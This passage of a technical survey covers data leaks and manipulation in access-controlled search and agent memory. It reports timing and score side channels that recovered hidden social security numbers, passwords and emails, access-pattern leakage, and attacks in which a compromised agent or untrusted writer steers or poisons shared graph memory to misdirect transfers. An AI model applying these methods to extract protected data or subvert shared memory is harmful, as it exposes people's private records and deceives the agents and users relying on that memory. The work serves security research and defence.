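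GitHub's website showed results in order but without scores, and a test that used only the order worked there too. The same test failed on Orchestrate.io because that hosted database weighted words by their position in the query.

### Timing in PostgreSQL

Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, removed the need to guess a whole value. Their model covers any system that uses post-filtering, which runs a query *Q* on data *D* and then applies an access policy *P*, so the user receives *P*(*Q*(*D*)). Pre-filtering applies the policy first and returns *Q*(*P*(*D*)). If the query only selects rows, both orders return the same rows, but they require different work, so response times may differ. If the query ranks its results, the scores can differ as well.

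The attacker in this model is a legitimate user who sends queries and, in some cases, adds records. The access control works as intended apart from these side effects.

The first case is *row-level security* in the database PostgreSQL, which attaches a policy to a table, such as "doctors see only the patients of their own clinic". PostgreSQL normally checks the policy before it runs the user's conditions, since a condition could copy a hidden value into an error message. But this often means reading the whole table instead of using an index. PostgreSQL therefore makes an exception for simple operators such as "equals" and "less than", which it labels *leakproof* because they can't reveal a value in that way. It may look these up in an index first and check the policy only on the matches, so that

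total time ≈ time to find the matches + time to check the policy on them.

The second part grows with the number of matches, including hidden ones. A search that matches only hidden rows returns the same empty result as a search that matches nothing, but takes longer. Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison discovered this in 2023 and used it to test for one value at a time.

Espiritu and Cash built a hospital database with a million patients and 10,000 clinics, and took the role of a doctor trying to learn about other clinics' patients. The policy looked up the doctor's clinic in a second table. On a quiet server, they could tell hidden matches from no matches almost without error by measuring each query once. When other users pushed the processor load to 95%, accuracy fell to 96.4%, but repeating each measurement four times raised it to 99.9%. With the attacker about 3,000 kilometres away, accuracy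 on a quiet server was still 99.8%.

The leak depended heavily on how long the policy took to check. A simpler policy compared each row with a value stored in the user's session. With this policy on a quiet server, one measurement was right 72.7% of the time, and eight measurements raised that to 95.6%. At 95% load, eight measurements were right only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

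With range queries, an attacker can use these yes-or-no answers to search for unknown values. The attacker asks whether the table contains any social security number in a given range, then splits each range that does in half and tests the halves. About 30 halvings isolate one number among the billion possible nine-digit numbers. To recover all the values, the number of tests grows with |*S*| log |*D*|, where |*S*| is the number of values present and |*D*| here is the number possible. The measurements have to be very accurate, because one wrong answer can make the attacker discard a whole range. At 99% accuracy, the chance of completing 30 steps without an error is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 99.9% accuracy, it is about 97%.

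Espiritu and Cash recovered 99.99% of the million social security numbers, with almost no false ones, using 40.4 million queries over two and a half hours. They extrapolated that trying every possible number would have taken two billion queries and nearly three days. Running four searches in parallel cut the time to 42 minutes and still found 99.5% of the numbers. Running eight strained the database so much that they found only about half. Halving also doesn't help when almost every possible value is in use. All but five of the 100,000 postcodes occurred in the table, and testing them one by one took 3.3 minutes, compared with seven minutes for halving.

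The attack then combined conditions to find which values belonged to the same patient. Given the values in a sample of 100,000 patients, it matched every social security number to its postcode and age. This took 1.3 hours and 14.3 million queries, or about 143 per patient. When the attack began with postcode and age instead, which many patients have in common, timing noise reduced the share of recovered rows to 45.6%.

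### Scores in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch

In these two search engines, Espiritu and Cash found no timing difference as reliable as PostgreSQL's, so they used scores instead. They also found a new leak in autocomplete. When a user types the start of a word, the engine looks up the indexed words that begin with those letters, including words from hidden documents, and uses how common they are to calculate the score. The score of a visible document can therefore reveal whether any hidden word begins with "har", then whether one begins with "harg", and so on. Each step requires trying at most every possible character, so it becomes feasible to recover even a long random password.

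Indexes built to suggest results as the user types also store runs of two to four consecutive words. The same test works on these runs, and an attacker can join overlapping ones into longer passages. Espiritu and Cash tried this on emails from the Enron collection.

| Hidden emails | Different words | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 27,024 | 12 seconds |
| 10 | 410 | 560,884 | 4 minutes |
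| 100 | 2,875 | 5,976,118 | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 10,179 | 31,820,660 | 6 hours |

At every size, they recovered exactly the set of indexed words and word runs. Putting the runs back in order is less certain, since one run may continue in several ways and nothing marks where an email ends. Even so, the ten-email test produced long readable passages, one of which contained a login name and password.

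These are best-case results, as Espiritu and Cash acknowledge. The emails sat in a single index that nobody else was changing. On a live service, the count for a word may change between two queries and send the search down a wrong branch. An operator also ought to notice the attack, because it added about 1.9 million documents of its own for the 1,000 emails.

The attacker needs permission to add documents, but access rules often don't restrict this. OpenSearch's *Document-level security* states that the feature limits what a role can read but not what it can write.

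### Putting the permission into the index

Espiritu and Cash closed the PostgreSQL channel with two changes. They sorted each index by clinic first and then by the patient's details, so that each clinic's entries sit together. They also rewrote the policy, which had put the clinic lookup inside a function that PostgreSQL's query planner could not inspect. The new policy uses a plain subquery instead, so the planner can go straight to the part of the index for the doctor's clinic. The search then never touches another clinic's rows, so hidden matches cannot slow it down.

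With both changes, the timing test was right between 49.0% and 52.5% of the time, no better than chance. With either change alone, it was still right every time, so a developer who adds the new index but keeps the old policy gains no protection from this attack.

The method works only if the policy can be written as a condition on the leading column of an index. "Same clinic" fits, but a rule that depends on several properties of each row may not. Tables with many searchable columns need many such indexes, and searches by staff allowed to see all clinics become slower. An earlier proposal by Dar and colleagues makes the database check the policy on a dummy row when nothing matches. This hides the difference only for values that occur at most once, and it slows every search that finds nothing.

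The equivalent for search engines is to count words only in documents the user may read, as Wumpus does. Wang and colleagues suggested taking the counts from public text instead, which requires less computation. They ranked a test collection of about 530,000 documents using word counts from the Enron emails. The share of relevant documents among the top five was 0.43, compared with 0.44 using the collection's own counts, and searches took about 1% longer. The test used English prose and only 150 queries, so the result may not hold for program code or for a store with many personal names that don't appear in public text.

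Weighting words by public counts doesn't stop autocomplete from leaking hidden words. If the engine adds up the weights of all words that begin with "harg", a hidden "Hargreaves" changes the total no matter where its weight came from. Espiritu and Cash therefore recommend that the engine expand a prefix only into words the user may see, or leave prefix matches out of the score. Giving each tenant a separate index stops the leak completely, but someone has to run and pay for all those indexes.

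### Why vendors treat these channels as minor

Espiritu and Cash reported their findings to Elastic, PostgreSQL and OpenSearch in January 2026. Elastic rated them low priority, and the other two sent only a basic acknowledgement. The vendors have published more informative reasoning, some of which is sound.

According to PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges*, even its protected views are secure only in the sense that hidden rows do not reach functions that might leak them. The manual also warns that users may still infer things about hidden data from run times, and that anyone worried about such "covert channels" would probably be unwise to grant any access to the data. This warning is honest, but it is hard to follow for developers who chose row-level security precisely so that they could grant access to part of a table.

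Albe (2024), in *Restrict EXPLAIN (ANALYZE) for RLS and security_barrier views*, proposed closing a much simpler leak that requires no timing. A PostgreSQL command explains how a query ran, and its output can include a line such as "rows removed by filter: 1". Albe reported that the project did not consider this a security bug, and argued that this was only because the documentation already mentioned such weaknesses. Another developer, Dean Rasheed, objected that there were other ways to get the same number. Albe withdrew the proposal after a discussion on the project's security list. The prevailing argument was that a determined attacker who can run any SQL query will get around row-level security anyway, so the restriction would make slow queries harder to diagnose without much gain in safety.

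That is a reasonable argument against fixing one leak among many. It is also a strong reason not to rely on row-level security against people who can write their own queries.

The other common defence is that an attack takes too much effort. Google Cloud's *Introduction to BigQuery row-level security* acknowledges that query duration can leak information about some rows in its BigQuery data warehouse, but adds that an attack would probably need a large number of queries or knowledge of how the table is divided. Google Cloud's *Best practices for row-level security in BigQuery* says that BigQuery also hides statistics such as the number of bytes processed for queries on protected tables. Espiritu and Cash did not test BigQuery, so Google may be right about its own product. In PostgreSQL, however, an attack takes some 30 tests to isolate one number and about 143 queries to complete one patient's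 row. A rate limit that makes it impractical to copy a million records may therefore do little to protect one patient whom the attacker has singled out.

The documentation of Apache ManifoldCF, open-source software that connects document stores to search engines, describes learning about hidden terms from scores as "theoretically possible". That description was fair in 2005, but it has understated the risk since 2017, when Wang and colleagues did this on GitHub.

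Other replies to their disclosure were more practical. Xen.do, a service that searches a user's email and cloud files, immediately stopped returning scores. GitHub passed the report to Elastic, which suggested separate indexes for small deployments but admitted that they might be too expensive for large ones.

### What carries over to agent memory

All of these experiments involved files, documents or database tables, and an attacker who chose the exact queries, so applying their results to agent memory is an inference. Espiritu and Cash expect their attacks to be strongest when the attacker queries the database directly, and leave open how much an attacker could recover through an application that permits only certain queries. A chat with an agent is an unusually unpredictable application of that kind.

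BM25 scores can leak information about hidden records only if a memory system ranks by keyword and counts words across several users' records. Exact vector search and HippoRAG 2 don't use BM25, so they don't have this leak, though hidden records can still affect scores in HippoRAG 2's graph walk. Zep does use BM25, but whether one user's records affect another's scores depends on how the index is laid out. Giving each user a separate index keeps the word counts separate. If all users share one index, with a label marking who owns each record, the counts are probably shared too, unless the search engine separates them.

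Developers can check whether two accounts share counts with the test that Wang and colleagues ran on Alice and Bob. They need two accounts, a word that occurs nowhere else, and access to the raw scores. If one account's score falls when the other account stores the word, the counts are shared.

The attacker also needs permission to add records, which is easy to get because a user can often ask the agent to remember something. But the agent may summarise or reword the text before storing it, so a carefully chosen word may be lost.

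A user who sees only the agent's answer is in a much weaker position than the attackers in these studies. Scores don't normally appear in an answer, and Zep's rank fusion discards them even earlier because it uses only positions. An 8% drop in one word's weight then matters only if it changes the order of two records with close scores, and the user notices only if the new order changes which records reach the model or how the model uses them. The agent may also reword the query before searching, and the model may phrase the same facts differently each time.

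Copying a whole store this way looks impractical. At three seconds per answer, the 31.8 million queries used for the 1,000 emails would take about three years, even if every answer revealed a score. An attacker could more plausibly confirm a single guess, such as that someone in the company has a file on Hargreaves. The order-only test on GitHub showed that confirming a guess doesn't require scores, but GitHub displayed the full order of results, and an agent usually doesn't.

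Timing differences are even harder to detect through an agent. In the PostgreSQL experiment, an entire query took about 0.2 milliseconds on average, and the signal was a fraction of that. An agent takes seconds to answer, probably spending most of that time generating text of varying length. An attacker could average over many attempts, but would need far more of them than in the database tests.

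This protection disappears when the observer is another agent or a tool instead of a person reading answers. A search tool may return the ranked list with its scores, without the delay of writing an answer. If several agents share a store and one is compromised, that agent is in nearly the same position as the attackers in the Elasticsearch tests. An agent that writes its own SQL for a table with row-level security has the same access as the doctor in the hospital test, and so does anyone who can dictate its queries. Developers should therefore judge the risk by what the least trusted caller of the memory search receives, which may be much more than the user sees.

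## What the list of selected records reveals to an observer

Scores and response times reveal hidden records to the person searching, but the list of selected records can reveal to somebody else what that person was searching for. Suppose our claims officer's agent retrieves claim 4471, a guideline on water damage and the checklist for referring cases to the fraud team. She is allowed to read all three, but anyone who sees their titles can guess that she suspects fraud.

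Several parties may see such a list. The company that hosts the store can watch which records its machines read. An engineer may find the record numbers in a debugging log, and another agent may receive them with a shared result. The policyholder might get a letter that cites the fraud checklist as a source.

An observer can learn about the agent's questions even if the record numbers mean nothing by themselves. If the agent fetches records 118, 2207 and 3051 on Monday and again on Thursday, the two questions were probably about the same thing. Security researchers call the trace of what a search fetches its *access pattern*.

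### Overlapping lists in encrypted search

The leak first became known in *searchable encryption*, which lets customers store encrypted documents on somebody else's server and still search them. Song, Wagner and Perrig published a practical scheme in 2000. By the time *SoK* (Fuller, Varia and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the field, Google and Microsoft offered such products.

In the usual design, the customer's software turns each search word into a fixed code, and the server returns the documents that match the code. The server's operator can't read the word or the documents, but sees the code and the identifiers of the matching documents. *A Highly Accurate Query-Recovery Attack against Searchable Encryption using Non-Indexed Documents* (Damie, Hahn and Peter, 2023) shows how an attacker can recover the search words from this information. The attacker has some similar documents, such as the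 mailbox of the target's colleague, and knows the words behind about ten of the codes.

The attack works because related words tend to occur in the same documents. For each unknown code, the attacker measures how much its list of documents overlaps with the lists for the ten known codes. The attacker then searches a set of documents similar to the stored ones for a word that occurs alongside the ten known words about as often. The attacker adds the most confident matches to the known set and repeats the process. The attack recovered around 85% of the queries in under two minutes. It needed only similar documents, whereas most earlier attacks needed exact copies of at least a fifth of the stored ones. Padding the lists with false matches stopped the attack but took extra storage and bandwidth.

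Similar questions retrieve overlapping lists of records, even though vector search has no fixed code for each word. *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU* (2026) points out that an overlap shows the operator that two encrypted queries concern the same region of the store. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) applies the same idea to the records. If *Q*ⱼ is the set of queries that returned record *j*, then |*Q*ⱼ ∩ *Q*ₗ| counts the queries that returned both *j* and *l*. Records that often appear together are probably about similar things, so the counts give a rough map of the store. The attack needs no scores or ranks, and it still works when each record has a code name, because the same code name appears every time.

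*Spruce* (2026), which describes a private search system, notes that an attacker without known queries or a comparable collection can infer which records belong together but not what they are about. In an office, however, that missing information is easy to come by. A colleague who knows that the officer spent Monday on flood claims can already tell what one group of records is about.

### An encrypted query with a visible shortlist

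Kurilenko (2026), in *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search*, measured how much the list reveals when the query is secret. The provider gives each client a compressed copy of its search index, about 97 megabytes for a million passages. The client searches this copy, picks 100 candidates, and sends the provider a list of their identifiers along with an encrypted query. The encryption scheme allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the provider can compute exact scores without decrypting anything. The client then decrypts the scores and ranks the candidates.

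The provider can't read the query but knows which 100 passages the query retrieved and has their exact vectors. To test what this reveals, Kurilenko split each list of passages into two halves, averaged the vectors in each half, and compared the averages. Averages from the same request were nearly always more similar than averages from different requests.

The measure was the AUC, the probability that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching pair, with 0.5 meaning chance. Over 400 requests, it was 0.999997 with 100 candidates and 0.99943 with 20. Small error rates add up when an observer has to pick one match out of 400 requests. A wrong request could outrank the right one in up to about 23% of cases with 20 candidates, and 0.1% with 100.

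This test is easier than an observer's real task because both halves come from the same query. Two questions about one subject, worded differently on different days, would produce less similar lists. The test requests also drew on a million Wikipedia passages, which are probably less alike than one person's memories.

Shuffling the identifiers removes the information in their order, but it doesn't prevent the linking, because a set of vectors has the same average in any order. When Kurilenko estimated the query from the ordered list, one method placed the query's source passage in the top ten for 52.0% of requests and another for 83.25%, compared with 92.75% for the true query. Both methods relied on the order, so shuffling is still worthwhile. The test somewhat overstates how well they would work in practice, since each query had a single source passage to find, and a person's intention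 is harder to identify.

Sending fewer candidates doesn't solve the problem. With the first method, the estimated query recovered 39% of the true top ten from a list of 20, compared with 22% from a list of 200. The encryption was also fairly slow for the protection it gave. A search took a median of 286 milliseconds, compared with about 25 when the provider sent the candidates' vectors to the client.

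### What agents show of their own choices

An agent can also reveal its selection in an answer, a citation or the text it passes to a tool. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the records an agent selects from those an outsider can recover from its visible output. In the paper's tests, an attacker sends 30 prompts to try to make the agent repeat what it has retrieved. Depending on the system, even a document identifier in the output may count as a leak.

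Huang and colleagues then switched the retrieval rule from ranking records by edit distance, the fewest changes needed to turn one text into another, to ranking them by shared words. In a web-shopping agent that retrieved three of 200 memory records per prompt, the number of distinct records selected fell from 57 to 43 after the switch. All five language models tested still revealed every selected record.

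In a small tool-using system with five stored records, the same switch cut the number selected from five to two. DeepSeek and GPT-4o again revealed every selected record under both rules. MiniMax-M2.5 revealed something in 29% of trials under the first rule and 23% under the second. The narrower selector therefore exposed less of the store but did little or nothing to protect the records it selected.

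These figures depend on prompts designed to extract records. When Huang and colleagues removed the explicit requests for disclosure from the tool prompts, every model leaked in 7% of trials or fewer. But an observer who can see the fetches doesn't need the model to disclose anything. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that visit 70 to 140 web domains to research a question. Using only the addresses and timing of the visits, they recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts. Over several sessions, they also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. The agents were fetching web pages, but a host that logs memory reads would have a similar record.

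### Hiding which records a search reads

The easiest defence depends on the observer. Log readers and other agents see only the identifiers that the system gives them. The system can leave these out, or give every record a new random identifier for each search, which removes the repeated identifiers that *More Than You Expect!* exploits. Hiding the selection from the host is harder, because its machines have to find the real records.

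*Trusted hardware* keeps code and data in a protected area of a processor that the host can't read, but it doesn't hide which memory locations the code uses. *TENNOR* (2026) lists three places where this access pattern can leak: memory inside the protected area, encrypted memory outside it, and processor resources shared with other programs.

For a small store, the simplest remedy is to read all of it for every question. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) scans the whole database in a fixed order, so the reads are always the same. This may be fast enough for one person's memory. On an ordinary computer, Kurilenko's client scanned 100,000 compressed vectors in 2.5 milliseconds and a million in 25 milliseconds. A full defence would also have to scan the records' text, because fetching only the selected records would reveal which ones they were.

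*Oblivious memory* hides which records a search reads, without reading the whole store. Each time a search reads a record, the system also reads other slots, then moves the record to a new random place and encrypts it again, so two reads of the same record look unrelated to an observer. The work for each read grows at least with the logarithm of the store's size, and a search of an ordinary vector index takes many reads.

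Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *O2N2*, reduced this cost by changing the index. O2N2 builds many search trees, each covering the whole collection but dividing it up differently, and follows exactly one path down each tree, always of the same length. It also hides the reads inside the protected area, which most earlier systems leave exposed. Li and colleagues compared the systems on 8.8 million text passages:

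| System | Also hides reads inside the trusted part | Share of true top ten found | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| O2N2 | yes | 85% | 56 ms |
| Standard graph index, adapted | yes | 90% | 1,210 ms |
| Compass | no | at least 90% | 470 ms |
| BiSON | no | 91% | 40 ms |

The times for Compass and BiSON come from their own publications and from different machines, so small differences mean little. All four times are much shorter than the seconds an agent spends writing an answer. Storage is the bigger obstacle for O2N2, which needed 2,540 gigabytes to find 80% of the true top ten, while the plain vectors would take up about 27 gigabytes.

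*Private information retrieval* lets a client fetch an item without the server's operator learning which one. In a common version, the client sends an encrypted list with a one for the wanted item and zeros for the rest. The server multiplies each item by its entry and adds the results, which leaves only the wanted item, still encrypted. *PILLAR* (Nguyen, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) uses private retrieval to fetch fixed-size groups of candidates that share words with the query, and the client then ranks the candidates itself. With a simulated network delay of 50 milliseconds per round trip, its fastest setting took 0.098 seconds on 8.8 million passages. The fastest setting of PACMANN, an earlier system that walks through a graph one private fetch at a time, took 0.293 seconds.

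PILLAR protects questions about a public collection, so the server holds the documents unencrypted. An agent's private memory would need encryption as well. *Spruce* keeps copies of the encrypted records on two servers and completes the private fetch in one network round. The servers' operators must not compare what they see, which is hard to guarantee if one company runs both servers.

Decoys use fewer resources but give weaker protection. *MemTrust* (2026), a design for a shared AI memory, fetches the group of records it needs along with at least one decoy group. The paper estimates that one decoy doubles the computation for each search and halves the number of searches the system can handle. It calls the protection "strong" in some places and "best-effort" in others, and the second description seems more accurate. If a store has 1,000 groups and the system picks a new decoy each time,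 two searches for the same group will nearly always have only that group in common, so an observer can identify it by comparing them. Reusing the same decoy prevents this, but the repeated pair then shows that the question has come up again.

### Why trusted records don't keep the question private

None of this changes if the agent selects only from trusted and permitted records. Let A(*q*, *p*, *M*) be what the observer sees when principal *p* puts query *q* to store *M*. To hide the choice, the system must make

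A(*q*, *p*, *M*) indistinguishable from A(*q*′, *p*, *M*)

for any two queries *q* and *q*′. The deletion test keeps the query and changes the store, whereas this condition keeps the store and changes the query. A system can pass either test and fail the other. The fraud checklist may be authentic, and the officer may have every right to read it, but fetching it still suggests that she suspects fraud.

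Some restrictions may make the leak worse. If fraud files have their own namespace, the host can infer the subject of a search from the namespace that handles it, without seeing any record numbers.

Hiding which records are selected doesn't make the selection trustworthy. Li and colleagues prove that O2N2 returns the same results as an unprotected search of the same trees, so if planted records push a useful record off the list in the unprotected version, they also do so in the private version.

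Permissions are also harder to enforce when the operator can't see which record a user is fetching. In 2017, Fuller and colleagues found that few protected search systems enforced rules about who may read what. *P²RAG* (2026) adds such a check to private retrieval. Its servers multiply the fetched result by a secret list with a one for each record that matches the search and a zero for every other. A user who tries to fetch a record that doesn't match gets only zeros, and the operators still can't see which record the user requested.

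## How untrusted entries steer the choice among trusted records

The leaks described so far give information to someone who should not have it, whereas steering gives an untrusted writer some control over what the agent does.

Fei and colleagues tested steering on graph memories that several parties write to. They published their results in June 2026, and in a later version they changed their claims about what an attacker can do with text alone.

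### A transfer to the wrong author

In the main example, several agents share one graph memory. One agent has to send money to whichever of two authors was born first, so it looks them up in the memory. An attacker has taken over another agent, which still has its normal permission to read and write to the graph. The hijacked agent adds six links. It doesn't change any existing text, and none of its own text will appear in the result.

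When the paying agent searches, the selector finds the entities in the question and starts a random walk from them. Part of the walk now follows the new links, which favour a passage about Chris Evans. That passage rises to the top of the results, although it has nothing to do with the question. It comes from a trusted source, as does every other passage the agent reads, so a check on each passage's origin correctly approves them all. The agent still sends the money to the wrong author.

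The new links only divert probability that already flows out of the entities in the question. Fei and colleagues estimate the diverted amount from the graph as it was before the attack:

κ = (1 − α) Σ π(*s*) · *W* / (*W* + str(*s*)).

The sum runs over the starting entities *s* that the attacker has linked to the target record. Here π(*s*) is the probability of finding the walker at *s*, str(*s*) is the total weight of the existing links of *s*, and *W* is the weight of the new link. At each step, the walker jumps back to the start with probability α, which is 0.5 in HippoRAG 2. To a first approximation, the target enters the top-*k* if κ exceeds the gap between its score and that of the last selected record.

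In one test question, this gap was 0.00076. The question matched five entities. Four of them had a probability of about 0.001 and links with a total weight of 3, so a new link of weight 1 took a quarter of what flowed out of each. The fifth had a probability of 0.012 but links with a total weight of 20, so the new link took only 1/21. Together, the new links diverted

0.5 × (4 × 0.00025 + 0.00057) ≈ 0.00079,

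which is just more than the gap. The wrong record entered the results in fifth place. The correct record stayed first, so the agent could still have answered correctly.

Selectors that ignore links, such as plain vector search, don't respond to this kind of write.

### Two checks that can disagree

A *provenance check* looks at the selected records and asks who wrote them. It raises an alarm if

some record in R(*q*, *p*, *M*) is untrusted.

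A *selection check* applies the deletion test to untrusted links. Let *M*ₜ be the *trusted subgraph*, the memory graph with all untrusted structural writes removed. The check raises an alarm if

R(*q*, *p*, *M*) ≠ R(*q*, *p*, *M*ₜ).

A selector has selection integrity in the strict sense if it never triggers this alarm for any query. The revised paper uses a looser definition that allows a writer some influence in proportion to the score of its own records.

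In the water-damage example, the outdated guideline is an authentic office document, so the provenance check passes. If it drops out of the results once the compromised tool's link is gone, the selection check raises an alarm. All four combinations are possible:

| | Selection check passes | Selection check raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance check passes | normal retrieval | steering among trusted records |
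| Provenance check raises an alarm | an untrusted record that ranks high on its own text | an untrusted record in the results, and a choice that depends on untrusted links |

More detailed provenance doesn't remove the disagreement. In *MAP-Graph*, each memory entry stores its owner, its source, the earlier memories it came from and an optional trust label, so a check can reject a record that has a distrusted ancestor. But all these fields describe the record itself, and the guideline has no distrusted ancestor, so the check wouldn't reject it.

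The first version of the paper by Fei and colleagues stated the disagreement as a *divergence theorem*. It rests on three premises:

1. The provenance check judges only the selected records and their writers.
2. With the untrusted links in place, every selected record is trusted.
3. Without those links, the selector would have chosen a different set.

The first two premises imply that the provenance check passes, and the third implies that the selection check raises an alarm. The paper calls the proof "definitional unfolding" because the conclusion only restates what the two checks mean. The proof would hold even if no real selector met the second and third premises together. Whether real selectors do, how often, and whether harm follows are empirical questions.

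Fei and colleagues measured how often this happens on LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations between two people. One speaker played the victim and the other the untrusted writer. Depending on the attack, 27% to 35% of the changed selections contained nothing by the untrusted writer. The rest included at least one of that writer's records, so a provenance check that distrusted the writer would have flagged them. These warnings would have been of little use, however, because more than half the questions need something the untrusted speaker said, so the check would also flag many ordinary searches.

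A selection check can also raise needless alarms, because it detects influence even when that influence does no harm. In one LoCoMo test, Fei and colleagues varied the weight of the added links. In 316 cases, their calculation predicted that the links were too weak to change the selection. The selection changed anyway in 18% of these cases, but no answer became wrong.

### How often the agent gets it wrong

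For the main harm tests, Fei and colleagues built HippoRAG 2 graphs from LoCoMo and from sets of questions that require facts from several passages. They added links that favoured one wrong passage, then had Qwen2.5-72B answer from the top five results. They counted only questions that the agent had answered correctly without the attack. In the revised version, an answer was harmful if it failed an automatic text match with the correct answer and a language model also judged the two to be different.

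To test actions, they gave the agent a tool that added a transfer to a sandbox ledger, so no money moved, and asked it questions whose answer named the recipient. In a further test, the attack came from another agent that shared the memory, as in the example of the two authors.

| Test | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, harmful answers | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, harmful answers | 10.8% | – |
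| MuSiQue, harmful answers | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| LoCoMo, harmful answers, median | 14.5% | 13% |
| Transfers to the wrong recipient | 28 of 499 | 22 of 499 |
| The same with several agents | 17 of 132 | 14 of 132 |

The revised rates are the same or slightly lower. A record-level provenance check permitted all 22 of the misdirected transfers in the revised test.

The selection changes far more often than the answer does. Six links of modest weight changed the selected records for 32% to 50% of the questions that HippoRAG 2 answered through its graph. Most answers stayed the same, presumably because the other selected passages still contained what the model needed. MuSiQue was affected most, possibly because its questions combine more facts, so each missing passage matters more.

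Individual LoCoMo conversations varied widely around the median, from 8% to 40%. The median also makes the overall loss sound larger than it was. The agent answered only 30.3% of the LoCoMo questions correctly without an attack, and the links lowered this by 2.4 percentage points. But the small average loss should not reassure a user who relies on the agent for payments, because an attacker who can choose which transfer to target may need only one success.

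The attacker doesn't have to know the right answer. In the first version, an attacker who didn't know it still caused harmful answers 3.95% of the time. But the threat model assumes that the attacker knows which entities a query will match, or at least which ones the victim tends to talk about. This is a reasonable assumption for a shared memory, because the attacker can read the graph.

The bigger limitation is that Fei and colleagues had to insert the attack links into HippoRAG 2's graph themselves, because it has no interface for adding links directly. These results therefore apply when an attacker has access to the graph database or when a memory lets its writers add links.

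### Steering with text alone

The first version of the paper tested attackers who could add only text in 35 conditions and found no hidden harm in any of them. Text strong enough to change an answer also appeared in the results, where a provenance check could catch it. This evidence suggested that a memory that refused direct writes to its links would be safe from hidden steering.

The revised version overturns that conclusion. Its text-only attacker wrote one short passage for each entity that a question would match, and each passage related that entity to one in the record just below the cut-off. HippoRAG 2 extracted links from these passages as it would from any others. On 200 new HotpotQA questions, the selection changed in 36.5% of cases even though it included none of the attacker's passages. Similar passages about unrelated entities did not change the selection.

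The attack changed 8 of the 140 correct answers to wrong ones, and in 6 of those cases the model's input contained none of the attacker's text. Those 6 cases are only about 4% of the correct answers, but there were none in the first version.

The earlier explanation still seems partly right. In a related test, the share of questions with a hidden change fell from 33.0% to 26.5% when the attacker increased the number of passages per entity from one to twenty. When the attacker adds more text, more of it probably shows up in the results.

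Two other attacks did far more damage. Both used Graphiti, and neither relied on a random walk.

| Untrusted write | Correct answers before | Share turned wrong | Share turned wrong by harmless writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the victim's own facts | 66 | 70% | 2% |
| One message contradicting a fact | 66 | 64% | 5% |

The repetition attack exploits an optional ranking method in Graphiti that favours facts mentioned in more messages. When somebody submits an exact copy of an existing fact, Graphiti merges it with the original and counts another mention. The other speaker in a conversation resubmitted a median of five of the victim's facts, which pushed the correct one out of the top ten. The store gained no new statement, and the model read only what the victim had said. The 70% comes from a favourable subset, because Fei and colleagues tested only the 162 of 430 questions for which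 ten resubmissions were enough to displace the correct fact.

The contradiction attack needs a single ordinary message. Zep's *Facts* explains that new data can lead the system to mark an earlier fact as no longer valid. In the tests, one contradicting message from the other speaker caused Graphiti to invalidate the victim's correct fact in 158 of 187 cases. An application that searches only for valid facts then can't find the correct fact.

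A provenance check doesn't fix this. Fei and colleagues used one that removed every fact the other speaker had supported, and 64% of the correct answers still became wrong. The check can remove the contradicting statement from the results, but it leaves the victim's fact marked as expired. The deletion test would also have to undo that mark.

The divergence theorem covers only checks on who wrote the records, so a check that reads their contents could in principle do better. Fei and colleagues tried A-MemGuard, a published defence that compares retrieved memories with one another and discards outliers. It prevented none of the 42 wrong answers from the contradiction attack. Of the 42 corresponding answers from before the attack, it made 9 wrong by discarding the correct record as an outlier.

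### Two attacks that put the bad record in front of the model

Fei and colleagues describe MemoryGraft and Oracle Poisoning as earlier attacks that write graph structure directly, but only Oracle Poisoning does. In both attacks, unlike in steering, the model reads the attacker's content.

Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, attacked an agent that saves records of successful jobs in a flat store, without links, and imitates them when a similar job comes up. The agent read what looked like ordinary documentation and ran the code inside it, which built a memory of 100 sound records and 10 unsafe ones. The unsafe records recommended shortcuts such as skipping data validation, and carried labels like "validated" and "safe". They were 9% of the store but made up 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved over 12 ordinary requests. These figures don't measure how often the agent would have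 followed the bad advice.

A provenance check can stop this attack because the unsafe records themselves are in the results. Srivastava and He propose that the agent sign each record of a job it actually completed, and discard unsigned records after retrieval. The check as they describe it would not restore the sound records that the unsafe ones displaced. In their test, it would have left 25 of the 48 records, or about two per request instead of four.

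In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) wrote false facts into a working knowledge graph of about 42 million nodes that represented software code. In one scenario, three invented nodes described a request passing through a nonexistent function that cleaned its input. Nine models then had to say whether the code was protected against SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in user input. In all 269 valid trials, they accepted that it was.

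That result depends heavily on the yes-or-no format of the question. When the researchers instead asked three of the models for an open-ended security analysis, the models accepted the false claim in 3.3%, 6.9% and 55.2% of trials. The yes-or-no format may still better reflect routine use, since agents often query a tool to settle one specific point.

In these tests, the agent retrieved the false nodes with an exact database query, without any ranking, and reasoned correctly from them. A selection check would raise an alarm because the result changes when the false nodes are removed, but so would a provenance check on each node. The graph had no provenance records.

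In a variant of the attack that is harder to catch, the researchers changed the properties of a real node, for example to say that the security team had reviewed a function. Three models accepted the changes in 96.6% to 100% of trials, even when they could compare the node with its earlier state. The node's origin was authentic, so a provenance check would have to record who made each change as well as who created the node. Graphiti has the same gap for expired facts because it doesn't record whose message retired them.

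Giving the agent a tool to search the actual source code helped considerably. With this second source, the three models accepted the false claim in 0% to 25% of trials, though there were only ten trials per model. The tool helped because the code contradicted the graph. In a steering attack every passage is true, so there is no false statement for a second source to contradict, although an independent search might still find the passage that the attacker pushed out.

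### Who can write links in practice

Memory software commonly allows direct writes to a graph. Zep's *Manually Updating the Graph* describes calls that add nodes, connect two nodes with a relationship, and update existing nodes and links. Fei and colleagues found similar access in LightRAG, another graph-based retrieval system, and in the reference memory server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Any agent connected to that server can create links.

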